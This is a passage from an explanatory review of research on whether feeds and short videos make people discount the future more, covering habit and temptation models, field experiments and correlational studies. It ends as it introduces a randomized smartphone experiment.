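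The exercise doesn't work for every kind of outcome. *Is episodic future thinking effective in mitigating the influence of time preference* (2025) reports no significant effect on how people weighed nearer years of life against more distant ones. Even when the exercise does work, the effect may be brief. A student who chooses more patiently while thinking about a wedding may go back to her usual choices as soon as she stops, and a single session can't show whether her time preference has changed lastingly.

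Studies that test people before and after training come closer to answering that question, but the training has succeeded much less often. Scholten and colleagues found 19 such studies, most of them with patients or people who smoked or drank heavily. About a quarter found reductions in discounting, according to *Long shots into the future*, the Psychonomic Society's summary of the review. In one of these, 25 people with internet gaming disorder discounted less steeply after group therapy. But the comparison group was healthy people who received no therapy, so the gamers might have improved anyway.

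Some training has made people more patient about one kind of reward but not another. In two studies covered by Scholten and colleagues, with 102 and 348 participants, people trained in mindful eating discounted delayed food less steeply than the control groups did, but their discounting of money was unchanged. A feed could in principle make people less willing to wait for entertainment without affecting their answers about money.

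### Guessing what the experimenter wants

People who have just spent ten minutes picturing their future can easily guess that the researchers hope they will now choose the later reward. In an online experiment with smokers, those who did the future-thinking exercise were better than the control group at working out what the experiment was about. Analyses across many experiments suggest that such guesses don't explain the whole effect. How much they do explain is hard to say, especially in experiments with imaginary money, where participants can please the researcher without giving up real money. Brañas-Garza and colleagues found that people generally answer hypothetical and paid questions alike, but their participants hadn't just done an exercise designed to make them patient.

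Participants are less likely to answer just to please the researchers when the choices involve real money and the test comes long after the training. A shop owner in Uganda who wanted to please the researchers 15 months after a course would have had to give up immediate money to do it. In the Liberia trial, the men described themselves as more patient a year after therapy, but their choices between real payments showed no effect. A researcher who had relied on the men's own descriptions would have reported a success. The men may have learned how a patient person talks, or the therapy may have changed something that choices about money don't measure.

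The same problem could bias research on feeds in the opposite direction. Many people already believe that phones ruin their attention and self-control. If researchers ask them to scroll for half an hour and then test their patience, some may give the impatient answers they think the researchers expect.

### Poverty, stress and disaster

Poor people tend to discount future money more steeply than rich people, and low income itself seems to cause some of the difference. *Psychological Effects of Poverty on Time Preferences* (Bartoš, Bauer and colleagues, 2021) cites research in Vietnam that used rainfall to isolate changes in income unrelated to people's characters, and research in Ethiopia on severe droughts. In both countries, discounting was steeper among people whose incomes had suffered.

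But on a money task, a shortage of cash can look like impatience. An American study of low-income households, also cited by Bartoš and colleagues, found that just before payday people were more present-biased in choices about money, but not in choices about when to do tedious work. The approach of payday seems to have changed how badly they needed cash without changing their time preferences.

Bartoš and colleagues designed an experiment in which cash didn't matter. They hired 289 farmers in northern Uganda to do a dull manual task on two days, one week apart, and gave them a budget of minutes to spend watching entertaining videos instead. The farmers decided how many of those minutes to use on the first day. Before deciding, half considered how they would cope with a serious misfortune, such as major damage to their crops. The other half considered a similar but minor problem.

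The farmers who had thought about serious misfortunes chose 1.7 more minutes of early video, an increase of about 8% on a base of 21 minutes. They took as long over their decisions as the others and seemed no more distracted, so carelessness is an unlikely explanation. About 40% of all the farmers gave at least one pair of inconsistent answers, which suggests that many found the task confusing, but the effect remained when the researchers left those farmers out. Few experiments on patience use a reward so similar to what a feed offers. The results show that worry can make people more inclined to watch videos now and work later. However, the farmers chose soon after thinking about misfortune, so the experiment did not measure how long the effect lasts.

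Losing money may have a similar effect even when it leaves people no poorer than others. In a Zurich laboratory, Haushofer and colleagues gave randomly chosen students more income to begin with, then took some away, so that they ended up with the same amount as students who lost nothing. Those who had lost income still made more present-biased choices.

Stress could plausibly explain the link between poverty and impatience, but short bursts of it don't seem to make people more impatient. *No effects of acute stress on monetary delay discounting* (Forbes, Nitschke and colleagues, 2024) pooled 11 laboratory studies with 14 comparisons. Researchers stressed participants by, for example, having them hold a hand in ice-cold water or give a speech to a panel of judges, then tested their discounting within two hours. The average difference from the control groups was −0.18 standard deviations, with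 a confidence interval from −0.57 to 0.20. That interval is wide enough to include a moderate effect, so the evidence is weaker than the paper's title suggests.

A 2014 meta-analysis by Fields and colleagues found a moderate-to-large link between stress and steeper discounting. Forbes and colleagues point out that most of its studies didn't induce stress. Many compared people's discounting with their answers to questionnaires about stress or hardship. The two results could both be right if long-lasting stress makes people impatient but brief stress doesn't. Impatient people may also get into more stressful situations, or poverty may cause both stress and impatience.

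Kaiser and colleagues cite two studies as evidence that severe shocks such as wars and natural disasters can change time preferences, though the effects went in opposite directions. In Burundi, people exposed to violence in the civil war had higher discount rates, meaning they were less patient. In Sri Lanka, workers exposed to the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami had become more patient. A disaster may convince some people that the future is too uncertain to plan for, and others that they should save in case there is another.

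### Can experience make people less patient for good?

Almost all the training experiments try to make people more patient, partly because no school would accept a program designed to make its pupils permanently impatient. Scholten and colleagues included only studies that aimed to reduce discounting. They also left out experiments that merely placed people in a particular environment, such as a gambling venue. Those experiments most resemble opening a feed. The experiments that do push people toward impatience, such as those in Zurich and northern Uganda, are brief and measure the result almost at once.

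Something that raises patience can't necessarily be reversed to lower it. In Becker and Mulligan's model, a child who has learned to picture the future has acquired a skill, and people don't necessarily lose a skill because a distraction is available. But feeds can take up far more time than a course. Someone who scrolls for two hours a day spends as long on it in eight days as the Istanbul children spent on their lessons. The hours aren't equivalent, because the lessons were designed to change how children think about the future and a feed isn't. Still, a short course's failure to change adults doesn't prove that years of daily scrolling would have no effect.

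The strongest evidence for a lasting change toward impatience concerns teenagers. Bertermann (2026), in *The Adolescent Origins of Patience*, used data on 80,000 people in 76 countries to compare people from the same country who were different ages when a natural disaster, an inflation crisis or a government default struck. Those who lived through such events between the ages of 13 and 17 were less patient in the long run. Similar events earlier in childhood or in adulthood had no detectable effect. Most of the change would then have happened before adults were first tested, which would help explain why retests find so little change in their average patience.

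Bertermann found a similar pattern among the children of immigrants in Germany when the instability had occurred in their family's country of origin. These teenagers hadn't lived through the crisis, which suggests that the effect is psychological and doesn't depend on material hardship. Hardship isn't entirely ruled out, because some of their families may have been sending money to relatives. The survey also didn't follow the same people from before a crisis to after it, so the comparison is valid only if people born a few years apart in the same country would otherwise have been equally patient.

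Bertermann's result appears to conflict with the school trials, in which courses for 14- to 16-year-olds had no detectable effect on patience. This is probably because a national crisis is a far more powerful experience than ten hours of financial education. If so, the teenage years would be the most worrying time for a feed to have a lasting influence, and studies of adults might miss it. But disasters and defaults give teenagers a reason to distrust the future, whereas a feed mostly makes the present more entertaining. None of these studies tested whether years of small, immediate rewards have the same effect.

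## How can a feed make people act impatiently without changing their time preferences?

A feed can lead people to choose immediate rewards more often, without changing how much weight they give to the future, by offering a better immediate reward. On her free evening, the hyperbolic student from the first section values her exam result at 8.3. She studies if the alternative is a television program worth 7 but scrolls if it is a feed worth 10, even though her discount rate is the same in both cases.

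She may not be making a mistake, since the feed is more fun than the television. It is more worrying when people use a feed more than they planned to. Present bias or temptation can explain these cases, and people showed both long before feeds existed. Because adults' average discount rates seem to change so little, this explanation is a serious rival to the idea that feeds make people less patient.

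### Habit and temptation

Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021), in *Digital Addiction*, treat addiction as a combination of self-control problems and habit formation, in which past use of an app raises the desire for it now. In their model, a person chooses an amount of use x in each period and carries a stock of habit s into the next one:

s(next) = ρ × (s + x),

where ρ is between 0 and 1 and is higher when habits last longer. The benefit of using the app in a period, in dollars, is

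u = (η/2)x² + ζxs + φs + (ξ − p)x.

Here ξ is the app's basic appeal and p is its price. The negative number η makes each extra hour worth less than the last, ζ is how much a habit raises the value of another hour, and φ is the habit's direct effect on well-being. People judge their future use by u when they plan ahead, but when the time comes they choose as if the benefit were u + γx, where γ is temptation.

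If a person ignores the effect of today's use on tomorrow's habit, she keeps using the app until another hour seems to add nothing, which happens at x = (ξ − p + ζs + γ)/(−η). With ξ − p = 2, ζs = 1, η = −2 and temptation γ = 1, she uses the app for two hours. Choosing in advance, without the temptation, she would have picked an hour and a half. The model's discount factor is constant, so the extra half hour doesn't come from a change in time preference.

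To estimate the size of these effects, Allcott and colleagues recruited about 2,000 American adults with Android phones in spring 2020. Participants installed an app that recorded their use of Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. The researchers count all six as social media, although people also use browsers for other things. They offered a random quarter of participants $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use over three weeks. In a separate random assignment, they gave 60% of participants a tool for setting daily time limits on their apps. A new limit took effect the next day, and most participants couldn't override it immediately.

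The payments reduced use by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. In the three weeks after the payments stopped, the paid group still used the apps 19 minutes a day less than the control group, and in the three weeks after that, 12 minutes less, as one would expect if the apps are habit-forming. Participants predicted this lasting effect quite accurately, but they hardly acted on it. They knew about the bonus three weeks before it began, and someone who took full account of their own habits would have started cutting down then to make the later reduction easier. Participants' early reduction was only 12% of what the model predicts for such a person.

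The limits reduced use by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over 12 weeks. Nobody paid participants to set them, but 78% set limits that restricted their use and kept them through the final weeks. On average, participants would give up $4.20 to keep the tool for three weeks. People who always did what they planned would have no reason to give up money for it. The control group underestimated their future use by only about 4%, so most people seem to know roughly how much they will scroll and would still like to scroll less.

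The full effect of self-control problems is probably larger than 22 minutes, because using an app less today also weakens tomorrow's habit. The researchers' model puts the full effect at 48 minutes a day, which is 31% of social media use. In a simplified version, 22 minutes grows to 48 if each minute cut from someone's regular use reduces the amount they want by a further 0.54 minutes (a number chosen to match the researchers' result). Cutting 22 minutes then removes another 12, then about 6, and so on, for a total of 22/(1 − 0.54) = 48 minutes.

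The 22 minutes comes directly from the experiment, but the 31% is less certain because it depends on assumptions about how habits fade and how demand responds to temptation. The participants were volunteers, the surveys walked them through setting limits, and the study took place early in the coronavirus pandemic. But the researchers also assumed that the limits removed self-control problems completely, and if the limits removed only some of them, the true share would be higher.

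*Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026), a policy brief written six years after the experiment, emphasizes how much people differ. Self-control problems account for less than 10 minutes of daily use for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%. The brief estimates that these problems cost American users about $20.3 billion a year, but notes that people can overuse a service and still get a lot of value from it. The results may understate the problem on current feeds, because short videos have become much more common since 2020 and the study included nobody under 18.

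A habit changes only how much a person wants to use the app. Someone with a strong Instagram habit may be as willing as ever to wait for money. But the experiment doesn't rule out a broader change, because if three weeks of lighter use had made people more patient in general, they would also have used the apps less afterwards. Habit is the simpler explanation, but it is an assumption of the model and wasn't tested against the alternative.

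### Why one-minute clips are hard to stop watching

Allcott and colleagues divide time into three-week periods, which are too coarse to explain why one evening of scrolling goes on so long. *Just One More Clip* (Bao, 2025) models a viewer who decides after every video whether to watch another. Each minute of video has a true value x relative to whatever else she could be doing. Temptation adds κ to the apparent value of each minute, but only for the next χ minutes, and this window moves forward as she watches.

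Suppose a minute of video is worth 3 cents less to the student than a minute of studying, so x = −3. Temptation adds 5 cents to the apparent value of each of the next two minutes of video. Each of those minutes then seems worth 2 cents more than studying, but she still values later minutes correctly, at −3 cents.

| When she decides | Minute 1 | Minute 2 | Minute 3 | Minute 4 | What she does |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
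| Before clip 1 | +2 | +2 | −3 | −3 | Watches, plans to stop after clip 2 |
| Before clip 2 | Watched | +2 | +2 | −3 | Watches, plans to stop after clip 3 |
| Before clip 3 | Watched | Watched | +2 | +2 | Watches, plans to stop after clip 4 |
| Before a single four-minute video | +2 | +2 | −3 | −3 | Total is −2, so she doesn't start |

With one-minute clips, the student always plans to stop within two minutes and never does. After an hour she has lost $1.80 worth of studying time by her own valuation. With four-minute videos, she never starts, because she has to consider all four minutes together and only two of them tempt her.

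More generally, a video of n minutes seems to be worth nx + min(n, χ)κ. A one-minute clip seems to be worth −3 + 5 = +2, because all of it falls within the tempting period. A 100-minute film seems to be worth −300 + 10 = −290, because temptation covers only its first two minutes. A viewer whose x is below zero dislikes the videos on reflection, but will watch them anyway if x is above both −κ and −κχ/n. As videos get shorter, more people meet this condition, even though nobody's x, κ or χ has changed.

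Bao (2026) shows, in slides for *Just One More Clip*, how present bias can produce this kind of temptation. Suppose, as in the table, that a minute of studying brings a student a later benefit of 10 cents, a minute of video brings her immediate pleasure worth 7 cents, and her β is 0.5. In advance, she prefers studying by 3 cents. When she has to choose, the later benefit counts for only 5 cents, so the video seems better by 2 cents. Her β is 0.5 whether the videos last one minute or an hour, but only the one-minute videos keep her watching.

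### What paying viewers planned

Bao estimated the model with data from an American app for short dramas. The most popular series had 80 one-minute episodes, and the first nine were free. Viewers unlocked the rest with tokens, which they bought in packs. According to the slides, the smallest pack cost $4.99 and covered about 8 episodes, at 62 cents each. The largest cost $29.99 and covered the whole series, at 37 cents an episode. A viewer who expected to finish the series would save money by buying the largest pack, so Bao treats the first pack a viewer bought as a record of how much they planned to watch.

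By this measure, paying viewers planned to watch 28 episodes on average but watched 51, or 82% more. One viewer repeatedly bought the smallest pack and finished the series in one night. But more than three-quarters of the 11,512 viewers in the data paid nothing, so these figures describe a minority who liked the series enough to buy tokens.

A small first pack could also be a sensible way to try the series. Suppose each viewer has a 50% chance of liking it enough to watch all 71 paid episodes. Buying the small pack first, and the large one only if they want to continue, would cost about $20 on average, compared with $30 for buying the large pack immediately. Half would stop after 8 paid episodes and half would watch all 71, for an average of about 40. We might infer from their first packs that they had planned to watch only 8, but none of them would have a self-control problem.

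Bao has some evidence against this explanation. Viewers' chance of continuing levels off after the first two episodes, which suggests that they quickly learn whether they like the series. Yet many were still buying small packs late in the series. In one check, Bao calculated what viewers would have saved if their first $4.99 pack in each stretch of the series had been a $9.99 pack. Between episodes 40 and 70, they would have saved an average of 20 to 30 cents in each of the first two ten-episode stretches and $2.62 in the third. These averages come from about 250 purchases. For most of the rest of the series, including the early episodes where most small packs were sold, the larger pack would have cost viewers more. Bao considers the check a lower bound because it includes viewers who had good reasons to buy a small pack. The check makes self-control problems likely for some viewers, but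 ordinary uncertainty probably explains part of the gap between 28 and 51.

How long temptation lasts is harder to estimate than the 82% gap, because it depends on the whole model, while the gap comes directly from purchases and viewing and stayed the same across versions. An April 2025 draft of Bao's *Just One More Clip* gave an average of 4.7 minutes, and the September 2025 paper gave 6.6. Marginal Revolution's *Short Videos, Big Self-Control Problems* (2026), a blog post with the abstract of the newest version, gives 11.2 minutes. Part of the increase may come from changes to the model, which by May 2026 allowed viewers to learn gradually how much they liked the series. All three estimates are longer than a one-minute episode and much shorter than the series, as the explanation requires, but the exact number could easily change again.

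The model also assumes that viewers have no idea their plans will fail. If the student foresaw the whole evening, she would never open the app. That assumption fits poorly with Allcott and colleagues' finding that people underestimate their use by only 4%, but the two studies measured different things. Allcott and colleagues reminded participants of their recent use and asked them to predict a three-week average, while Bao inferred a plan from one purchase in a new series. People may know that they scroll for two hours a day and still believe, each time, that they are about to stop.

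Short episodes may also be a smaller part of the problem than the simple table suggests. When Bao simulated seven-minute episodes in the September 2025 paper, the loss from temptation fell by only 17%. If temptation typically lasts 11 minutes, many viewers would still be tempted throughout a seven-minute episode.

### Simulated limits and breaks

Bao used the estimated model to simulate several changes to the app. The figures below are from the May 2026 slides, which update those in the 2025 paper. User surplus is the value viewers get from the series minus what they pay for it, excluding temptation.

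| Change to the app | Average user surplus | Profit per user |
|---|---|---|
| None | −$0.25 | $5.32 |
| Default time limit, $0.10 cost to switch it off | −$0.16 | $4.54 |
| Default time limit, $0.50 cost to switch it off | $0.06 | $3.87 |
| One-minute break when buying tokens | −$0.20 | $5.09 |
| Five-minute break when buying tokens | −$0.07 | $4.61 |
| No $4.99 pack | $0.21 | $4.01 |
| No $4.99 or $9.99 pack | $0.32 | $3.64 |

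In the 2025 paper, the average viewer gained 21 cents before any change, whereas in the slides the average viewer loses 25 cents. It is therefore unclear whether opening the series leaves the average viewer worse off. The estimated benefits of limits and breaks are similar in both. The time limit with a $0.50 cost improves surplus by 31 cents in the slides and 32 in the paper, and the five-minute break improves it by 18 and 21 cents, respectively. Every change also reduces the company's profit.

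A default limit works in the model because people underestimate how long they will watch. If the limit is ten minutes and the student plans to stop after two, she won't pay a cent in advance to remove it. The limit then stops her eight minutes after she meant to stop. Someone whose temptation covers the next 20 minutes would already plan to watch for more than ten, and might pay to remove the limit. But if the student could remove the limit at the moment it stopped her, she would pay any fee below 4 cents, because the next two clips would again seem worth that much.

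A break helps by delaying the next episode until it is no longer especially tempting. If people are tempted only by what they can have in the next two minutes, an episode that starts in five minutes won't tempt them in this way. Allcott and colleagues make a similar case for a short delay before people can extend their own limits. If temptation fades quickly, a wait of a few minutes will bring people's decisions closer to the ones they would have made in advance.

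Bao also extends the model to TikTok and estimates that self-control problems cost American users $10.2 billion a month, of which a default time limit could recover $6.8 billion. The total loss is about $122 billion a year for one app, six times what Allcott and colleagues estimate for all social media. The calculation assumes that TikTok users are tempted in the same way as viewers of a drama full of plot twists. Bao calls it a "fun exercise" in the slides, and its results deserve much less weight than those for the drama app.

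### When a platform takes engagement for enjoyment

A company might exploit its users' impatience without intending to. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) considers a platform that wants its users to be happy but can see only what they do. The paper compares the platform to a party host who notices that a guest has finished a bowl of potato chips and kindly refills it, when the guest was hoping the host would take the bowl away. If the bowl had contained salad, refilling it might have been right.

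In their model, each user has an impulsive side and a thoughtful side. The thoughtful side decides whether to open the app. After each post, if the post appeals to the impulsive side, the user goes straight on to the next one. Otherwise, the thoughtful side decides whether to stay. Three properties of the feed determine what happens:

- v is the average value of a post to the thoughtful side while it is still interested.
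- q is the chance, after each post, that the thoughtful side remains interested.
- p is the chance that a post appeals to the impulsive side, which the researchers call moreishness.

Every post also takes time that the user could have spent on something worth W. The thoughtful side wants 1/(1 − q) posts on average and gains v − W from each. After that, the impulsive side keeps the user scrolling for another p/(1 − p) posts on average, each of which costs W and brings nothing in return. This gives

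expected session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

expected net value = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p).

If the expected net value is negative, the thoughtful side never opens the app. The following example uses v = 1.5 and W = 1.

| Feed | Posts she wants | Extra posts | Session length | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original (q = 0.90, p = 0) | 10 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Interesting for longer (q = 0.93, p = 0) | 14 | 0 | 14 | 7 |
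| More moreish (q = 0.90, p = 0.8) | 10 | 4 | 14 | 1 |
| Even more moreish (q = 0.90, p = 0.9) | 10 | 9 | 0, because she stays away | 0 (would be −4) |

Both middle feeds increase the average session from 10 posts to 14. The first makes the user better off and the second makes her much worse off, but a platform that measures only session length can't tell them apart. If the platform continues to make the feed more moreish, sessions grow to 15 posts at p = 0.83, where her net value is zero. Beyond that point she suddenly quits. A user who deletes an app may therefore have been one of its most engaged users shortly before.

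Moreishness isn't always harmful. Kleinberg and colleagues also consider feeds in which more compelling posts are more valuable. Increasing engagement then makes users better off up to a point and worse off beyond it. Engagement is still greatest where users get no net benefit.

The user's preferences are the same in every row of the table, and only the feed changes. But the model leaves out habits, and it assumes that the user's thoughtful side foresees the impulsive scrolling, so the user never opens a feed that this side expects to be harmful. Bao assumes the opposite, which is why Bao's viewers can lose from opening the app. The people Allcott and colleagues studied seem closer to the user with foresight, since they predict their use well and would pay to restrict it. Kleinberg and colleagues don't estimate how moreish any real feed is, and real platforms have more data than session length.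 They show that longer sessions alone are not evidence that users like a feed more.

### Three ways to tell changed preferences from exploited ones

Researchers can't tell from impatient behavior on an app alone whether the feed has changed a person's time preferences or only made them act impatiently. They can check whether the impatience also appears away from the app, whether it lasts after the person stops using the app, and whether the person's advance plans have changed.

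If a feed only offers a tempting reward, its users should be as patient as anyone else when they choose between sums of money, or between work today and work next week. Researchers testing this would have to keep the feed out of reach, because participants might otherwise hurry through the questions to get back to it. Finding no difference in patience wouldn't rule out a change in time preferences, because the change might be limited to entertainment, just as the effect of mindful-eating training was limited to food.

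Waiting helps distinguish a lasting change from a temporary one. Temptation over the next 11 minutes should disappear soon after someone puts down the phone, and tiredness from a late night of scrolling should be gone in a day or two. Habits last much longer. The people Allcott and colleagues paid were still using the apps less four to six weeks after the payments stopped. If former heavy users go back to an app after a month, that may show only that the habit survived. Evidence of a change in patience would have to come from other choices they make after at least several weeks away.

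Advance plans can help show whether a person's time preferences have changed, because temptation doesn't affect them. In the quasi-hyperbolic example from the first section, with β = 0.5 and δ = 0.99, the student plans to study and then scrolls. If months of scrolling had reduced her δ to 0.94, she would plan to scroll. But a plan can't reveal every change in time preference. If scrolling reduced her β from 0.5 to 0.4, she would be more impatient about anything immediate, yet she would still plan to study, since β doesn't affect plans. Plans about the app can also mislead, since a stronger habit makes people want more of it even in advance.

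| What the feed has changed | Impatient away from the app? | Impatient after weeks without it? | Advance plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only what is on offer | No | No | Unchanged |
| The habit of using the app | No | No, but the pull of the app may remain | More use of the app, otherwise unchanged |
| Present bias (lower β) | Yes | Yes, if the change lasts | Unchanged |
| Discount rate (higher k or lower δ) | Yes | Yes, if the change lasts | More immediate rewards in general |

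The evidence on plans mostly points to exploitation. Most participants with access to time limits chose to restrict their future use, and many drama viewers were still buying small packs after 40 episodes. If watching had made them want to spend the whole evening on the series, they should have switched to larger packs. But about 42% of the participants in the American experiment didn't want to change how much they used their phones. Some of them had probably always been happy with that amount, while others may once have wanted to use their phones less and then changed their minds. Only a record of their earlier plans could distinguish the two groups.

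Allcott and colleagues propose a policy distinction that has the same difficulty. They call a feature addictive if people use it in the moment but would choose in advance not to have it, and engaging if they would choose in advance to keep it. A feature that had gradually changed people's advance plans so that they would choose to keep it would count as engaging, not addictive.

An experiment that pays people to use their phones less could apply the first two tests with little extra work. In their first survey, before any payments or limits, Allcott and colleagues had participants practice on a price list that offered survey payments at different dates. Researchers could give the paid and control groups such a list again several weeks after the bonus ended, to see whether less time on social media had made people more patient about money.

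## Does using phones and feeds make people discount the future more?

People who spend more time on their phones and social media tend to be slightly less patient about money. Most of the evidence comes from studies that measured phone use and patience at about the same time, so it can't show whether phone use makes people less patient or impatient people use their phones more. To find out, researchers would have to follow people over time or, better, change how much people use a feed. Some have tried, but their studies were too small or measured something other than discounting.

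### How strong is the link?

In their Berlin study, Schulz van Endert and Mohr measured phone use from the phones' own logs rather than from self-reports. They recruited 116 iPhone users, with an average age of 22, and photographed the screens showing how long each app had been used over the previous seven to ten days. This gave them usable records for 101 people. They left out passive uses such as music, television and navigation. Heavier users chose the delayed payment less often across 27 questions, with a correlation of −0.25. Each extra hour of daily use was associated with about 3 percentage points fewer choices of the delayed payment, which is less than one question.

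With only 101 people, the correlation is imprecise (95% confidence interval −0.42 to −0.06). It also depends on how the researchers counted phone use. When they included passive uses, it was −0.17 and no longer statistically significant. When they split phone use into eight kinds of app, only social media and games predicted impatience, while messaging and shopping did not. Testing eight categories makes a chance finding more likely, but most people would have picked these two in advance.

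*Time on social networking sites is associated with impulsive decision-making* (Pan, Lewin and colleagues, 2024) asked 225 American students how long they spent each day on Instagram, Facebook, Snapchat and X. The students also answered about 110 questions, such as whether they would prefer $130 today or $200 in a year. For every additional 56 minutes of average use, the odds of taking the immediate money were about 25% higher. That is the difference between taking it 70% of the time and about 74% of the time. Time on Instagram and X predicted impatience, but time on Facebook and Snapchat didn't.

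The students' estimates of their own use are hard to believe. The average times for the four sites add up to almost eight hours a day, and 69% of the students used all four. The researchers also divided each student's total time by the number of sites that student used, so someone who spent two hours a day only on Instagram counted as the same level of user as someone who spent two hours on each of the four sites.

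The statistical evidence is also weaker than it looks, because the analysis treats all 20,265 choices as independent. Each student made about 90 of them, and an impatient student will tend to be impatient throughout. If c is the correlation between two choices by the same student, after allowing for the amounts and delays on offer, the standard error should be √(1 + 89c) times as large as the one in the paper. At c = 0.1, it would be about three times as large and the link with average use would still be statistically significant, but above roughly c = 0.17 the link would no longer be significant. People differ quite consistently in their patience, so c could easily be higher than 0.17.

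Other studies have found little or no link. In *Delay Discounting of Monetary and Social Media Rewards*, Schulz van Endert and Mohr (2022) tested 214 people who used Instagram at least once a week. The correlation between their reported time on Instagram and their patience about money was −0.02, and it was also close to zero when they chose between fewer likes or followers now and more later. Inaccurate reports might have hidden a link, but in the Berlin study, reported phone time predicted impatience almost as well as logged time did.

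Novanská Škripcová and Viteková (2025), in *Problematic Short-Form Video Use, Instant Gratification, Impulsivity, and Psychological Distress*, found a correlation of only 0.05 between impatience and a scale of short-video addiction among 338 Slovak students. But they measured impatience with just four questions, which gave a reliability of 0.41 (1 would mean no measurement error), and the addiction scale had a reliability of 0.77. With those reliabilities, a true correlation of 0.25 would have appeared as about 0.25 × √(0.41 × 0.77) = 0.14, which is within the margin of error around the observed 0.05. Students with higher addiction scores reported less self-control, with a correlation of 0.34, but this partly reflects overlap between the measures, because the addiction scale includes a question about trying and failing to watch less.

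Two further studies found weak links in different groups. *The importance of time perspective in media multitasking behavior* (Rogojina, Kantner and Gentile, 2025) studied how often 381 American students used several media at once. *FREQUENCY OF SOCIAL MEDIA USE IS ASSOCIATED WITH DELAY DISCAOUNTING* (Walton, Moss and colleagues, 2024) studied 120 adults aged 55 and over. In the table below, a positive number means heavier users were less patient about money. The figure for older adults is a regression coefficient that adjusts for age, and the others are simple correlations.

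| Study | People | Measure of use | Link with impatience (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schulz van Endert and Mohr, Berlin | 101 | Logged phone time | 0.25 (0.06 to 0.42) |
| Schulz van Endert and Mohr, Instagram | 214 | Reported Instagram time | 0.02 (−0.11 to 0.15) |
| Novanská Škripcová and Viteková | 338 | Short-video addiction scale | 0.05 (−0.06 to 0.16) |
| Rogojina and colleagues | 381 | Reported media multitasking | 0.16 (0.06 to 0.26) |
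| Walton and colleagues | 120 | Reported frequency of social media use | 0.17 (0.01 to 0.33) |

A true correlation of about 0.1 would fall within all five intervals, although the studies measured different kinds of use. That correlation would account for about 1% of the differences in patience between people.

The differences are larger when researchers compare problematic users with other people. Huang, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal distortion may mediate the association between problematic mobile gaming*, found that 21 problematic mobile gamers discounted money more steeply than 77 other people. They cite a meta-analysis of 78 studies of behavioral addictions, mostly not about gaming, in which the average difference was 0.53 standard deviations. *Neurocognitive function among individuals with problematic social media use* reports a similar pattern among 79 people, though the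 result was barely statistically significant. People selected for these studies because they had lost control of a habit might well have been impatient before they picked it up.

### Impatient people may simply scroll more

This correlation can arise even if the feed doesn't change anyone's discount rate. Suppose the five students in the earlier example about stable discount rates all install a feed for the first time. Eva, whose k is 0.10, scrolls that evening while the other four study. A survey the next day would show that the heaviest user was also the least patient, even though nobody's k had changed.

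Rogojina and colleagues interpret their results to mean that a preference for immediate rewards partly explains why some students use several media at once more than others do. Other researchers take similar correlations as a warning about how phones affect people. The correlations fit both interpretations equally well.

Something else could also cause both the scrolling and the impatience. A student who is short of money might take the immediate payment because she needs it, and scroll because it is free. In the Berlin study, the link barely changed when the researchers controlled for age, education and disposable income, so those factors probably don't explain it. The researchers couldn't control for things they hadn't measured, such as loneliness or a bad year at university.

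If phones gradually made people less patient, those who had owned a smartphone longest should be the least patient. In the Berlin study they were, if anything, slightly more patient (a correlation of 0.11), though this could easily be chance. This test is weak because participants of about the same age probably got their first phones at around the same time.

The older adults were 69 on average, so they had lived most of their lives before social media existed. If patience is easier to change in the young, a link between impatience and social media use at this age is more likely to come from impatient people choosing to use social media. But this was one small study, its result was only just statistically significant, and Walton and colleagues leave open whether social media use causes impatience or the reverse.

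### Following teenagers over time

Surveying the same people repeatedly can at least show which change came first. In a study led by Guanxing Xiong, 1,567 first-year high school students in eastern China answered questionnaires three times, six months apart. According to Petrova's *Study links short-form video addiction to a decline in teenagers’ academic coping* (2026), a news report on the research, students with higher scores for short-video addiction in the first survey had a shorter future time perspective in the second. A shorter future time perspective predicted more difficulty coping with everyday setbacks at school in the third. Coping also seemed to affect addiction, since students who coped well at the start were less likely to report addiction six months later.

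*A digital Skinner box* (2025) reports a similar cycle among 1,143 Chinese high school students, surveyed twice, six months apart. Anxiety predicted later video addiction, video addiction predicted later anxiety, and a reduced ability to delay gratification appeared to link the two in both directions. Observing all three steps in order would take at least three surveys, so part of the order is assumed.

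A more basic problem is that this kind of analysis can mistake lasting differences between people for effects. *A digital Skinner box* uses a cross-lagged panel model, which predicts each student's later score from both earlier scores. For the link from video to future time perspective, the equation would be

F₂ = a × F₁ + b × V₁ + error,

where F₁ and F₂ are a student's future time perspective in the first and second surveys, and V₁ is her video addiction score in the first. Researchers interpret b as the effect of video, because the equation already takes account of where each student started.

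Suppose, however, that video has no effect at all. Each student has a usual outlook on the future that doesn't change, and students with a shorter outlook watch more videos. Each questionnaire measures this outlook imperfectly, so the two future time perspective scores have a correlation of 0.6. The video score has a correlation of −0.3 with both of them. With all scores in standard deviations, the equation gives

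b = (−0.3 − 0.6 × (−0.3)) / (1 − 0.3²) = −0.13.

With 1,567 students, the standard error would be about 0.02, so the false effect would look very convincing. It arises because a single questionnaire doesn't fully capture a student's outlook. If two students have the same average score in the first survey but one watches far more videos, the heavy viewer's usual outlook is probably shorter than her score suggests, and she may have answered on an unusually good day. Six months later her score falls back toward her usual level, and the fall appears in the model as an effect of the videos.

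If the video scores are equally stable, the same calculation gives −0.13 for the supposed effect of future time perspective on later video use. A researcher would then conclude that addictive viewing and short-term thinking reinforce each other, when neither affects the other. Both Chinese studies report this kind of mutual influence. It may be real, but lasting differences between students would produce the same pattern.

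Researchers can avoid this error by adding a separate term to the model for each student's usual level and testing whether she becomes more focused on the present after watching more than usual. This requires at least three surveys. Xiong's team had three, but Petrova doesn't mention whether their model included these terms. Even a model that includes them can't rule out temporary causes. A student who falls behind in mathematics, for example, might start watching more videos within weeks and lose interest in her future over the following months.

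These studies also didn't measure delay discounting. Xiong's team asked students how often they thought about the long-term consequences of their actions, which is closer to a planning horizon. In the Berlin study, a similar questionnaire had a correlation of only 0.07 with patience about money, and it wasn't reliably related to phone use either. Short videos might therefore make teenagers think less about long-term consequences without changing their discount rates.

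### Giving smartphones to people who had none

Researchers can avoid these problems by randomly assigning who gets a phone. *Answering the missed call* (Hadar, Hadas and colleagues, 2017) reports an experiment that did this in Israel in 2013 and 2014, when researchers could still find young adults who had never owned a smartphone.

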